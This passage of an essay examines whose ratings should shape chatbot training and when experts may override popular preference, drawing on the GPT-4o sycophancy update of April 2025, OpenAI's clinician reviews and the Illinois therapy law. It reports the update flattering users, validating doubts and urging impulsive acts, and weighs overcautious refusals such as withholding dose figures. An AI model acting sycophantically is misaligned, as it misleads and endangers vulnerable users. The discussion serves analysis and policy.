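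Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017) write in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* that people with first-hand experience of a poor state of health usually, though not always, value it more highly than people who imagine it. *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* pooled 30 studies and found a modest average difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If valuations follow a bell curve, the average patient values a health state more highly than about 58% of the public do.

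A larger gap for a particular illness can change which treatments look worthwhile. Suppose patients value a health state at 0.7 and the public values it at 0.5. A cure that lets someone spend ten years in full health instead of in that state gains 3 QALYs by the patients' values and 5 by the public's. A drug that extends someone's life by ten years in that state gains 7 by the patients' values and 5 by the public's. Using the patients' higher values therefore makes the cure look less valuable and the life-extending drug more valuable.

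Much of the disagreement is about adaptation. A person who goes blind learns new skills, takes up different activities and often comes to care about different things. Someone imagining blindness tends to think about the shock of losing their sight and to overlook everything that blindness leaves untouched, which is an argument for asking patients. The argument for asking the public is that people also adapt by denying how ill they are, forgetting what full health was like, or expecting less from life. Philosophers use the example of a happy slave, whose contentment is poor evidence that slavery is good for him.

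In *Whom should we ask?*, Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020) reviewed 82 articles that argued for asking either patients or the public. They conclude, with reservations, that patients are the more accurate source because they know the health state better. They also find that many of the arguments for asking the public have nothing to do with accuracy. Taxpayers fund health care, which may be a reason to let them decide how to spend the money, but it doesn't help them know what life with arthritis is like. A developer makes the same mistake by using one set of weights for both facts and aims.

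Opponents of patients' valuations also worry that patients have a vested interest in getting treatment. Helgesson and colleagues answer that patients often rate their health higher than the public does, which makes treatments that would improve it look less valuable. This is a good answer for cures but not for drugs that prolong life, because a high rating makes the extra years look more valuable. Still, it shows that a developer shouldn't assume people with a stake will exaggerate in their own favour. It is better to check whether their answers would actually benefit them.

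Evidence hasn't settled which group should get more weight. England's NICE recommends using the public's valuations of health, while Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers those of people who have the condition. Brazier and colleagues found in 2017 that most of the other national agencies they looked at preferred the public's valuations, though Australia, Canada and Scotland also accepted people's valuations of their own health.

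Health researchers who ask the people affected run into practical problems that a developer would face too. People in very poor health are the hardest to recruit and the least able to complete a long questionnaire. Of more than 46,000 Swedes rating their own health, only 0.1% were in the worst category for mobility. Brazier and colleagues roughly estimate that researchers would have to screen a million people to find 200 in a health state that affects 0.02% of the population. Former patients with the worst withdrawal symptoms may be missing from a panel for the same reasons, which would make the panel too optimistic about withdrawal.

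Some studies suggest that people who have been through mental illness rate it as worse than the public does, which is the reverse of the usual gap. In Swedish and Chinese surveys where people valued their own health, anxiety and depression had the greatest effect of the five problems measured. A lay panel that judges advice about depression may therefore underrate how much a relapse matters.

Brazier and colleagues favour a compromise in which the public still does the valuing but first learns what the condition is like. In one experiment, members of the public raised their valuations after listening to recordings of people with rheumatoid arthritis describing how they had adapted. Discussion alone may do less. A panel of 15 people valued 41 health states repeatedly over six months, and their answers did not change significantly after group discussion, though nobody told them about patients'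 own valuations. Brazier and colleagues admit that it is hard to prove the new valuations are better informed, because the usual evidence is only that they have moved closer to patients'. A developer could copy the method cheaply by having lay raters read two or three patients' accounts of withdrawal before they mark the antidepressant reply. It should choose accounts of easy withdrawals as well as hard ones, or it will steer the raters.

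### Keeping the groups apart

Another option is to calculate two results, one from each group's values, and give both to whoever decides. Brazier and colleagues advise against this for health spending, because officials would have no rule for cases where the results conflict and might decide similar cases differently. This is a real drawback, but reporting a single number would hide the conflict.

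In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed a way to keep the groups separate. They trained a model on online comments that thousands of people had rated for toxicity. The model predicted how each rater would mark a comment, rather than the average rating. A user then chose the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system drew matching raters from the pool and predicted their verdicts, repeating the draw many times to get a stable result. The juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

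A jury makes the weights visible, since anyone can count the seats. For the antidepressant reply, a developer might choose four psychiatrists, four former patients and four other members of the public. If it instead drew 12 jurors at random from a population in which 5% had been through prolonged withdrawal, there would be a 54% chance that none of the 12 had. But the developer still has to decide how many seats each group deserves, and the jurors' opinions are predicted by a model. If the pool contains only a handful of former patients, the model will predict their opinions from those of people who resemble them in other ways.

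*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a model that predicts which group a possibly offensive comment is aimed at, then predicts how members of that group would rate it. A comment about disabled people would therefore be judged by the predicted ratings of disabled people, however few of them were among the raters. The paper also reports that questions about raters' experiences online could replace many of the more intrusive questions about who they were.

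Both methods came from research on hate speech, where the comment usually makes clear whom it insults. It is harder to tell whom a piece of advice would hurt. The promise that symptoms will be gone within ten days would hurt people with prolonged withdrawal, but nothing in its wording identifies them. Someone has to know that such people exist before a model can predict what they would think.

Later researchers have built similar ideas into chatbot training. In 2026, Sana and colleagues drew panels from the PRISM raters that are in effect juries of real people. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues sorted raters into groups by their preferences, learned a separate reward model for each group, and trained the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group was least satisfied. *Group Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) also gives extra weight during training to the groups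 a model serves worst.

Suppose one reply scores 7 out of 10 with the 95 raters and 2 with the five long-term patients, while another scores 6 and 5. The averages are 6.75 and 5.95, so ordinary training favours the first reply. A rule that protects the least satisfied group picks the second, because its lowest score is 5 rather than 2. This rule helps the patients without anyone having to measure how much the advice matters to them, but it would help them just as much if their objection were trivial. The result also depends on how the developer divides people into groups, and five patients among 100 raters may be too few for an automatic method to recognise as a group.

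### Negotiating a standard for each role

Methods that weight each group's preferences add them up into a single number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong thing to add up, because they don't record the values behind them and some values may have no common scale. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate the standards.

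Psychiatrists, patients and other users might agree that a chatbot that gives information about medicines must never promise a date by which symptoms will end, and that it should ask about earlier episodes before discussing when to stop. A chatbot that offers companionship would need other rules. Negotiation can also produce new replies, while voting, whether equal or weighted by stake, only chooses among replies that raters have already seen. The 95 raters like the encouraging line about life without medication and the five patients object to it, but both groups might accept a chatbot that says it only to people who have said they want to stop.

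The proposal leaves several problems unsolved. Somebody has to decide who takes part, and organised professions are better at negotiating than scattered patients. Standards that everybody can agree to may be too vague to settle a case, as the general criteria in the Samiksha project were. A general-purpose assistant may also change roles within one conversation, from giving information about tablets to acting as a confidant.

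Negotiation still requires weights, because the parties need to know what will happen if they fail to agree. If the developer would then take a simple vote, the 95 raters who like the encouraging line have no reason to compromise. They have a good reason if the developer would take stakes into account and the patients' stakes are large enough, because they would then lose the line altogether.

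## When experts should override popular preference

However ratings are weighted, a large enough group of satisfied raters can outvote the rest. The five long-term patients outweighed the 95 readers who liked the line about being free of medication, but 151 such readers would be enough to restore the line, and it would hurt the patients just as much. An override, unlike a heavier vote, removes an answer no matter how many people like it.

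### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals that score answers in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

OpenAI then put the new version through automated tests, safety checks and hands-on testing by staff. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. They were also more likely to come back daily, four employees told the New York Times, whose report appears in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

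Some OpenAI staff who tried the model by hand thought it "felt" slightly off. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so it had no figure to weigh against the good results. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' impressions justified holding back an update that users liked, and it released the update.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since described the launch as "the wrong call".

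Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But The Decoder, summarising the New York Times report, writes that the team responsible for the model's tone found the model too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If so, managers overruled a specific objection, which is a worse mistake than dismissing vague unease.

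The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest error was to put the results of automated tests and A/B tests above the testers' impressions. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and it hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about one that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease was little evidence of a problem with this one. But holding the update for a week or two to build a test for sycophancy would have done little harm, while releasing it affected a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The testers' impressions were good enough grounds for a delay, even if they couldn't justify a permanent ban.

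OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers who know its Model Spec thoroughly, so their expertise was in how the company wanted its models to behave, not in clinical practice or ethics. Some of the public also objected to the update, which caused a backlash once everyone had it. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first account, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An override in April would have favored the opinion users formed later over their first reaction.

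OpenAI then changed its release process so that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch. It committed to blocking launches over qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned an early trial phase for volunteers, and promised to publish known limitations with each update. These changes make testers' objections a formal part of the launch decision, but OpenAI didn't explain how many testers have to object or who makes the final decision.

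### The clinicians who judge ChatGPT

Later in 2025, OpenAI gave outside experts a larger role. In September it said that over 90 physicians in 30 countries would advise it on mental health and help evaluate its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). By late October, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had contributed, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal answers, analysing the models' answers, rating them for safety, and commenting on the company's general approach.

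Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 answers from a new version of GPT-5 and earlier models. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind to compare the new version with the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

| Type of conversation | Answers that clinicians reviewed | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o | Automated pass rate, August version | Automated pass rate, new version |
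|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI deployed the new version on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company also revised the Model Spec, which now states more explicitly that models should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may come from mental distress. Its standard safety tests for future models will cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide.

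The clinicians' figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI gives only the relative change. A 39% fall could mean that undesired answers dropped from 50% to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%. The automated tests show a much larger improvement, but they compare the new model with a different older one. They also measure compliance with OpenAI's own definitions, so the clinicians' ratings are the better evidence.

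The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether an answer was desirable. If they were all about equally strict, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be at most 0.42 at 71% agreement and 0.54 at 77%. Ratings this consistent can guide training when a developer averages hundreds of them, but they can't justify giving one clinician a veto over a single reply.

OpenAI, advised by clinicians, probably overrode what some users wanted, though it didn't report whether users liked the new answers. In one of its examples, a user prefers talking to chatbots over people. The new model thanks the user but adds that it is there to supplement the good things people provide, and that the user deserves connection with others too. A lonely user may feel rebuffed by this reply, even if a clinician might see it as a healthy nudge.

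An ordinary survey couldn't have shown whether the experts were right to override popular preference, because the people most at risk are so rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them, and if all seven got worse, the average rating would hardly move. Among 500 million users, the same rate comes to 350,000 people a week.

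### Advisers without a veto

In October 2025, OpenAI also set up a council of researchers in fields such as psychology and psychiatry to advise it on well-being. The council can't block anything. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it remains responsible for its own decisions.

The two sides soon disagreed over a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT hold erotic text conversations with adults. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, the council unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January 2026, but OpenAI was going ahead anyway. Members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to use the feature. The Journal relied on unnamed sources for its account of the meeting, so the details are less certain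 than the outcome. OpenAI confirmed in March that it had put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to an AFP report in The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

The advisers got the result they wanted, but perhaps for other reasons. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists several, including illegal scenarios in the models' output that engineers struggled to filter out, and investors who thought the likely profit too small to justify the damage to the company's reputation. The system for estimating users' ages also misclassified about 12% of minors as adults at one point, according to the Journal. ChatGPT has about 100 million users under 18 each week, so roughly 12 million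 could have got into erotic chats.

If the Journal's account is right, OpenAI didn't change its plans even though the experts it chose unanimously objected. A company with such a council shouldn't present it as a check on its decisions. But the council's objection didn't fully settle whether to allow erotic chats. Some OpenAI employees worried that the case for blocking them resembled the reasoning people once used to ban other taboo subjects, such as LGBT content. Psychologists can estimate how many adults would become dependent, but they have no special authority to decide whether an adult who understands that risk may take it.

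### An override written into law

Illinois legislators have given professionals far more power than OpenAI did. The state's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act became law on 1 August 2025 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB1806*, 2025). Southern Illinois Now reports that both chambers passed it unanimously.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. These professionals may use AI to schedule appointments, handle bills and keep notes, though they need the client's written consent if the AI works with a recorded session. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, which includes offering empathy to someone in distress. They must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can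 bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

The Illinois Act overrides people's preferences without anyone assessing the chatbot's answers. A company that sells chatbot therapy with no professional in charge breaks the law even if psychiatrists would approve of the replies. A self-help book full of bad advice is legal as long as it doesn't claim to be therapy. The Act also exempts religious counselling and peer support from people with lived experience, so legislators accepted that unlicensed people can help. They made no exception for people who can't afford a therapist or face a long wait for one.

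The Illinois Act should be easy to enforce against an app that calls itself a therapist. General chatbots are harder to classify, because the Act counts any service that people provide to "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental health as therapy. A chatbot that comforts a widower may improve his mental health without claiming to. Clinicians helped OpenAI teach ChatGPT to recognise distress, yet Illinois forbids therapists to let AI detect emotions in their own practice.

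Besides protecting clients, the law was aimed at "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers, according to a statement quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). As with lawyers and the licensing rules, a financial interest doesn't prove that the professions are wrong about the danger. But it is a reason to ask for evidence and to consider whether a narrower rule, such as a safety test for each product, would protect clients just as well.

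### Four grounds and how to test them

An expert might object to a popular answer because it rests on a factual error, because the people asking would reject it if they knew more, because it risks severe or irreversible harm, or because it harms someone else. Each reason needs a test, since a confident expert could otherwise stretch that reason to cover any answer she dislikes.

Factual error is the simplest ground for an override because votes can't change the facts. The expert should have to produce evidence that someone outside her profession can check, and show that the error could affect what the person receiving the advice does. Getting the year of a drug's approval wrong, for example, doesn't need an override. The correction should change as little as possible. In the antidepressant reply, only the promise that symptoms will be gone within ten days has to be removed. A former patient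 objected to that promise most strongly, so anyone with evidence should be able to report an error, whatever their qualifications.

A developer can test experts' claim that people would agree with them if they knew more. It can show one group of raters the popular answer and the one experts prefer, and show a second group the same pair with a short note on what the popular answer leaves out. If 70% of the first group and 25% of the second choose the popular answer, the claim holds. If 65% of the second group still choose it, informed people want that answer, and the experts need a different reason to override it. Experts who disagree with each other should write the note together, because one expert could easily slant it.

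This test has a limit. The experiment with warnings about flattery suggests that some kinds of influence still work after they have been explained, so a rater who has read the note may not judge much better than one who hasn't.

When a harm could be severe or irreversible, the expert has to estimate both how likely it is and what would happen to people who didn't get the answer. Refusing to discuss doses might prevent a few overdoses but lead other people to guess how much to take. The case for overriding popular preference is strongest when a safer answer would serve nearly everyone almost as well. Whether a harm is reversible also depends on whose position we consider. OpenAI could restore its old model within a day, but a user who had quit his job on the new model's encouragement might not get the job back.

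Harm to other people is the only reason for overriding popular preference that doesn't involve protecting users from themselves. A user's high rating of a reply doesn't measure its effect on others, such as her mother. But almost any personal decision disappoints somebody, and a chatbot that tried to prevent all disappointment couldn't help anyone leave a job or end an engagement. Experts should override preferences on this ground only when the advice makes concrete, serious harm, such as violence, fraud or the neglect of a child, noticeably more likely.

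### Paternalism and the right to refuse treatment

Overriding people's preferences for their own good is paternalism, which has long been criticised. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may restrain an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for his own good. He reasoned partly that people know their own circumstances far better than officials do, and that they develop judgement by using it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued similarly when he defended adult mode. He wrote that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025), though he said it would still block content that harms others and respond differently to users in a mental health crisis. OpenAI stood to gain users from the policy, but that doesn't refute the argument.

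Mill allowed one exception, for a man about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later called interference like pulling the man back soft paternalism, because it stops only choices that people haven't knowingly made. Hard paternalism overrides a choice even when the person understands it.

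Correcting a factual error is soft paternalism, and so is removing an answer that informed people would reject. Preventing severe harm may be soft or hard paternalism, depending on whether the person understands the danger. A developer therefore needs a much stronger reason to withhold a true answer about a risky choice than to correct a false answer.

Medicine has an established rule against hard paternalism. A competent adult may refuse treatment, even if the refusal will probably kill her. English law presumes that an adult is competent, and an unwise decision doesn't prove otherwise. She is competent if she can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, and communicate her choice. In a 1994 case, a man with schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot, although they gave him only about a 15% chance of surviving without the operation.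 The court found that he understood the decision and upheld his refusal. He survived and kept the foot, but his right to refuse didn't depend on that outcome.

This rule still allows some overrides. It lets a patient refuse what a doctor offers, but it doesn't entitle her to false information or to any drug she asks for. The woman on the antidepressant may stop taking it against her psychiatrist's advice, and nobody should remove an accurate answer because it might lead her to stop. But her decision is informed only if she knows how long withdrawal can last, so the rule also supports removing the ten-day promise.

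Unlike a doctor, who judges the competence of the patient in front of her, a developer sets one default for millions of people, most of them competent and a few in the middle of a manic episode. If the developer withholds an answer from everyone to protect those few, it treats the rest as though they couldn't decide for themselves. Where the chatbot can detect signs of a crisis, it is better to change the answer only for the people who show them. This won't catch everyone, so the most dangerous answers still need a rule that applies to all users.

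### Clinicians and ethicists

Clinicians clearly have standing to object to a wrong dose, but it is less clear whether ethicists have the same standing to object to bad moral advice.

One view is that ethicists should count among the experts, because deciding whether to override someone is an ethical problem. A psychiatrist can estimate the chance of a relapse, but she isn't trained to judge how high it must be before a chatbot may withhold something from a competent adult. Philosophers have worked out distinctions, such as Feinberg's, that apply directly to this question. An ethicist may also notice that a panel is applying one standard to erotic chats and another to gambling tips. On this view, if ethicists are left out, clinicians or product managers will answer the moral question without realising it.

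The opposing view is that ethicists should not be able to override popular preference, because they have no track record that others can check the way they can check a clinician's, and they disagree with one another about principles. Letting one of them block an answer that millions of adults want would impose one contested moral view on everyone else.

The second answer is more convincing when an expert gives only a verdict, and the first when she also gives her reasons. If an ethicist says only that a reply is wrong, the developer shouldn't remove it on her word. If she explains that the reply tells a man to read his wife's messages, and that nobody considered the wife's claim to privacy, anyone can examine her argument and look for evidence of harm. She should then be able to delay a release until the developer has answered her, as a tester at OpenAI should have been able to do in April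 2025.

Clinicians' advantage is limited to clinical questions, such as whether a person is having suicidal thoughts. Deciding how much affection for a chatbot is too much also involves judging how people should live, and on that a psychiatrist is in the same position as an ethicist.

### Three cases

The three answers below are invented, and in each case many users like an answer that experts dislike. The table shows which grounds apply.

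| Ground | Painkiller dose | End of life | Quarrel with a mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Yes | Only if the prognosis is wrong | Unsupported claim about blame |
| Informed askers would reject it | Almost certainly | Probably not | Unclear |
| Severe or irreversible harm | Yes | Not from the answer itself | Rarely |
| Harm to others | No | No | Usually minor |

A man with a bad cold and toothache asks how much paracetamol he can take. The chatbot replies that two 500 mg tablets four times a day are safe, and that he can add a hot cold remedy whenever he likes. Raters love the reply because it is short and practical. But many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. If each sachet holds another gram and he takes four, he will have had

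4 × 1 g + 4 × 1 g = 8 g

in a day, twice the usual adult maximum. This can destroy the liver, and he may feel fairly well for the first day, when treatment works best. A pharmacist can prove the error from the packets, and hardly anyone who understood it would still want the reply. The developer should remove the advice about the cold remedy even if 99% of raters preferred it. It should keep the correct dose, because a refusal to give any figure might send him back to guessing.

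In the second case, a 74-year-old man has pancreatic cancer that has grown despite chemotherapy. He asks the chatbot what will happen if he refuses a second course. It tells him that more chemotherapy usually adds weeks or a few months but often makes people feel worse, that he is free to say no, and that palliative care can relieve most of the pain. Patients rate this answer highly. Several oncologists rate it lower because they find it brutal and think he should hear it from his own doctor.

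The oncologists' dislike of the answer isn't a ground for an override. If the figures are right, the answer gives the patient what he needs to exercise his right to refuse treatment. He may die sooner after reading it, but from the cancer and by a choice the law leaves to him. The oncologists could still have a valid factual objection, since the chatbot hasn't seen his scans and his tumour may have a mutation that makes it respond to a particular drug. The reply should therefore present its figures as typical and include questions for his oncologist. The chatbot could also ask how much he wants to know before giving any figures, which would address much of the complaint about bluntness without hiding anything.

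The oncologists would have a stronger case if he had written that he was a burden and wanted it over with tonight. That would suggest suicidal intent and perhaps a treatable depression, and the chatbot should respond to the danger first. Clinicians know these signs better than most raters do. But refusing chemotherapy at 74 isn't a symptom of anything, so they should have to point to such a sign in his message.

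The last case is the chatbot reply that told a woman she had done nothing wrong in ignoring her mother's calls. A therapist and an ethicist both dislike it, but she gives it the top rating. None of the grounds for overriding her preference clearly applies. The chatbot had too little information to conclude that she did nothing wrong, but nobody can show that she did. Her mother may wait longer for a call, which is sad but isn't the kind of harm that justifies withholding an answer from an adult. A family counsellor might be sure that silence will backfire and still be wrong about this family. The developer should still give less weight to ratings like hers in training, and should train the model to acknowledge when its answer is based on only one side of the story.

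Experts can have good reason to block a model even when they would have none to block a typical answer from it. One flattering answer is a matter of taste, but if a model's answers favor the user in millions of quarrels, some will favor people who are violent, manic or badly mistaken. Someone will almost certainly be severely harmed, although nobody can predict which conversation will cause it. OpenAI was therefore right to withdraw the April 2025 update, even though most of its replies probably did no harm.

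### Reasons, names, appeals and results

An override needs safeguards because experts make mistakes and the public can't outvote them. The simplest safeguard is for the experts to write down their grounds for the override, the evidence and the part of the answer that has to change. A tester who thinks a model feels off may not be able to do this yet, so the developer could let an unexplained objection delay a release for a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, while somebody looks for the cause. The objection should then lapse unless someone has found a reason for it.

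A named person should then decide. In its account of the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI says that "we" decided, so outsiders can't tell who weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers. The person who decides shouldn't be responsible for increasing usage, because someone with that job will see a model that people return to every day as a success. An expert whose profession gains from the restriction shouldn't have the last word either. When the decision goes against a unanimous panel of advisers, the developer should publish the panel's objection and its own reply.

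The people affected should be able to appeal. Under the Illinois Act, a company gets a hearing before it has to pay a penalty, but there is no procedure for a resident who has lost a chatbot they found helpful. A developer could easily publish its list of overrides in plain language and let users, patients' groups and third parties challenge any of them. A challenge should succeed on evidence, such as a new trial or a group of patients whom the restriction has harmed. A petition alone shouldn't be enough, even with a million signatures. Someone who wasn't involved in the original decision should hear the challenge. Former patients should also be able to ask for the removal of an answer that the experts had approved.

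Finally, someone has to check whether the override worked, because a restriction that looks reassuring on paper can still fail. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the non-profit Common Sense Media tested the version of ChatGPT for teenagers and found that its guardrails weren't working as promised. OpenAI wouldn't necessarily have learned this from its users, since a teenager who gets past a guardrail has little reason to complain.

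Checking conversations for harmful replies takes a lot of work when harm is rare. If reviewers check n conversations and find no harmful replies, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 / n. To show that fewer than one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful reply, they would have to check about 30,000 and find none. Automated screening can reduce the work, but clinicians would need to check how much it misses.

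The review should also check whether the override did any harm. In the painkiller case, a developer could introduce the stricter answer for half of its users first, then ask both halves a few days later what they took and whether they understood the reply. If people who got the stricter answer took safer doses, the developer should keep it. If they gave up on the chatbot and guessed, the developer needs a better answer. If the override expired on a fixed date, say a year after the decision, someone would have to look at these results before renewing it.
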